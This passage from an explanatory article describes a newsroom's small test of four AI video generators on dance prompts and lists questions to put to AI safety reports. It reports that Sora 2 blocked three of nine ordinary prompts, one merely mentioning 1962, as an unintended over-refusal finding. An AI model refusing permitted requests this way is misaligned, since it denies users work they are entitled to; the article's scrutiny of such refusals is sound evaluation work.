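The Markup and its sister newsroom CalMatters tested whether video generators could depict particular dances, such as the Macarena or a folklórico dance from Jalisco; they did not set out to test safety. The reporters wrote nine prompts and ran each one once on Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3, producing 36 clips. One reviewer scored each clip as a pass or fail on six questions, with help from a second when needed, and dancers who knew the cultural dances checked those clips for accuracy.

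Of the 36 clips, 35 showed someone dancing, but none showed the requested dance. In 11 clips, the dancer's body or clothing changed unnaturally, for example with limbs that melted and re-formed. The sample is far too small to rank the four models, and the reporters state that they didn't attempt a comprehensive assessment.

The reporters' documentation is much better than that in most of the safety reports. They published every prompt and clip, identified the model version that made each clip, and stated that they ran each prompt once at default settings. They also list what they didn't test, such as uploaded images and groups of dancers, and explain that they wrote the prompts to suit OpenAI's guide, which may have disadvantaged the other models. Two outside researchers reviewed an early draft of the method.

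They also recorded every change they made when a filter intervened, which provides a small, unintended test of over-refusal. Sora 2 rejected three of the nine prompts over possible resemblance to third-party content. One named a pop singer, so that refusal may have been correct, but another only mentioned the year 1962. At OpenAI's highest published over-refusal rate, 5.4%, there would be only about a 1% chance of three or more rejections out of nine. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's table doesn't cover likeness in ordinary scenes, but the product could still be far more restrictive than a reader of the card would expect.

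Safety auditors can't copy all of this, because publishing harmful clips or working prompts would spread them. Auditors can still publish the number of prompts and attempts in each category, the result of every attempt, the exact model version and access route, and the scoring rules. They can share the prompts with vetted researchers.

### Questions to put to any safety report

For Sora 2, information about the route and the rules would have done most to reconcile the two figures, so the list starts there.

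- Which version did the testers use, on what dates, through which app or API, and with what account settings?
- What counted as harmful, and would the developer's own rules forbid it?
- Is each percentage a share of requests, of clips delivered, or of clips already known to be unsafe?
- How many prompts were there in each category, and how many clips and tries did each prompt get?
- What happened to blocked requests, failed clips and retries?
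- Who wrote the prompts, and had the developer already tuned its filters on them?
- Did the judge see movement and hear sound, and how often did it agree with people about these particular clips?
- How many permitted requests did the service block, and were they like the requests that ordinary users make?
- Which harms did the red team examine that have no published result?
- How many provenance marks survived ordinary sharing?
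- Who paid for the test, and do any of the testers work for a company whose product they scored?
- Could someone else repeat the test, and is the product still available to repeat it on?
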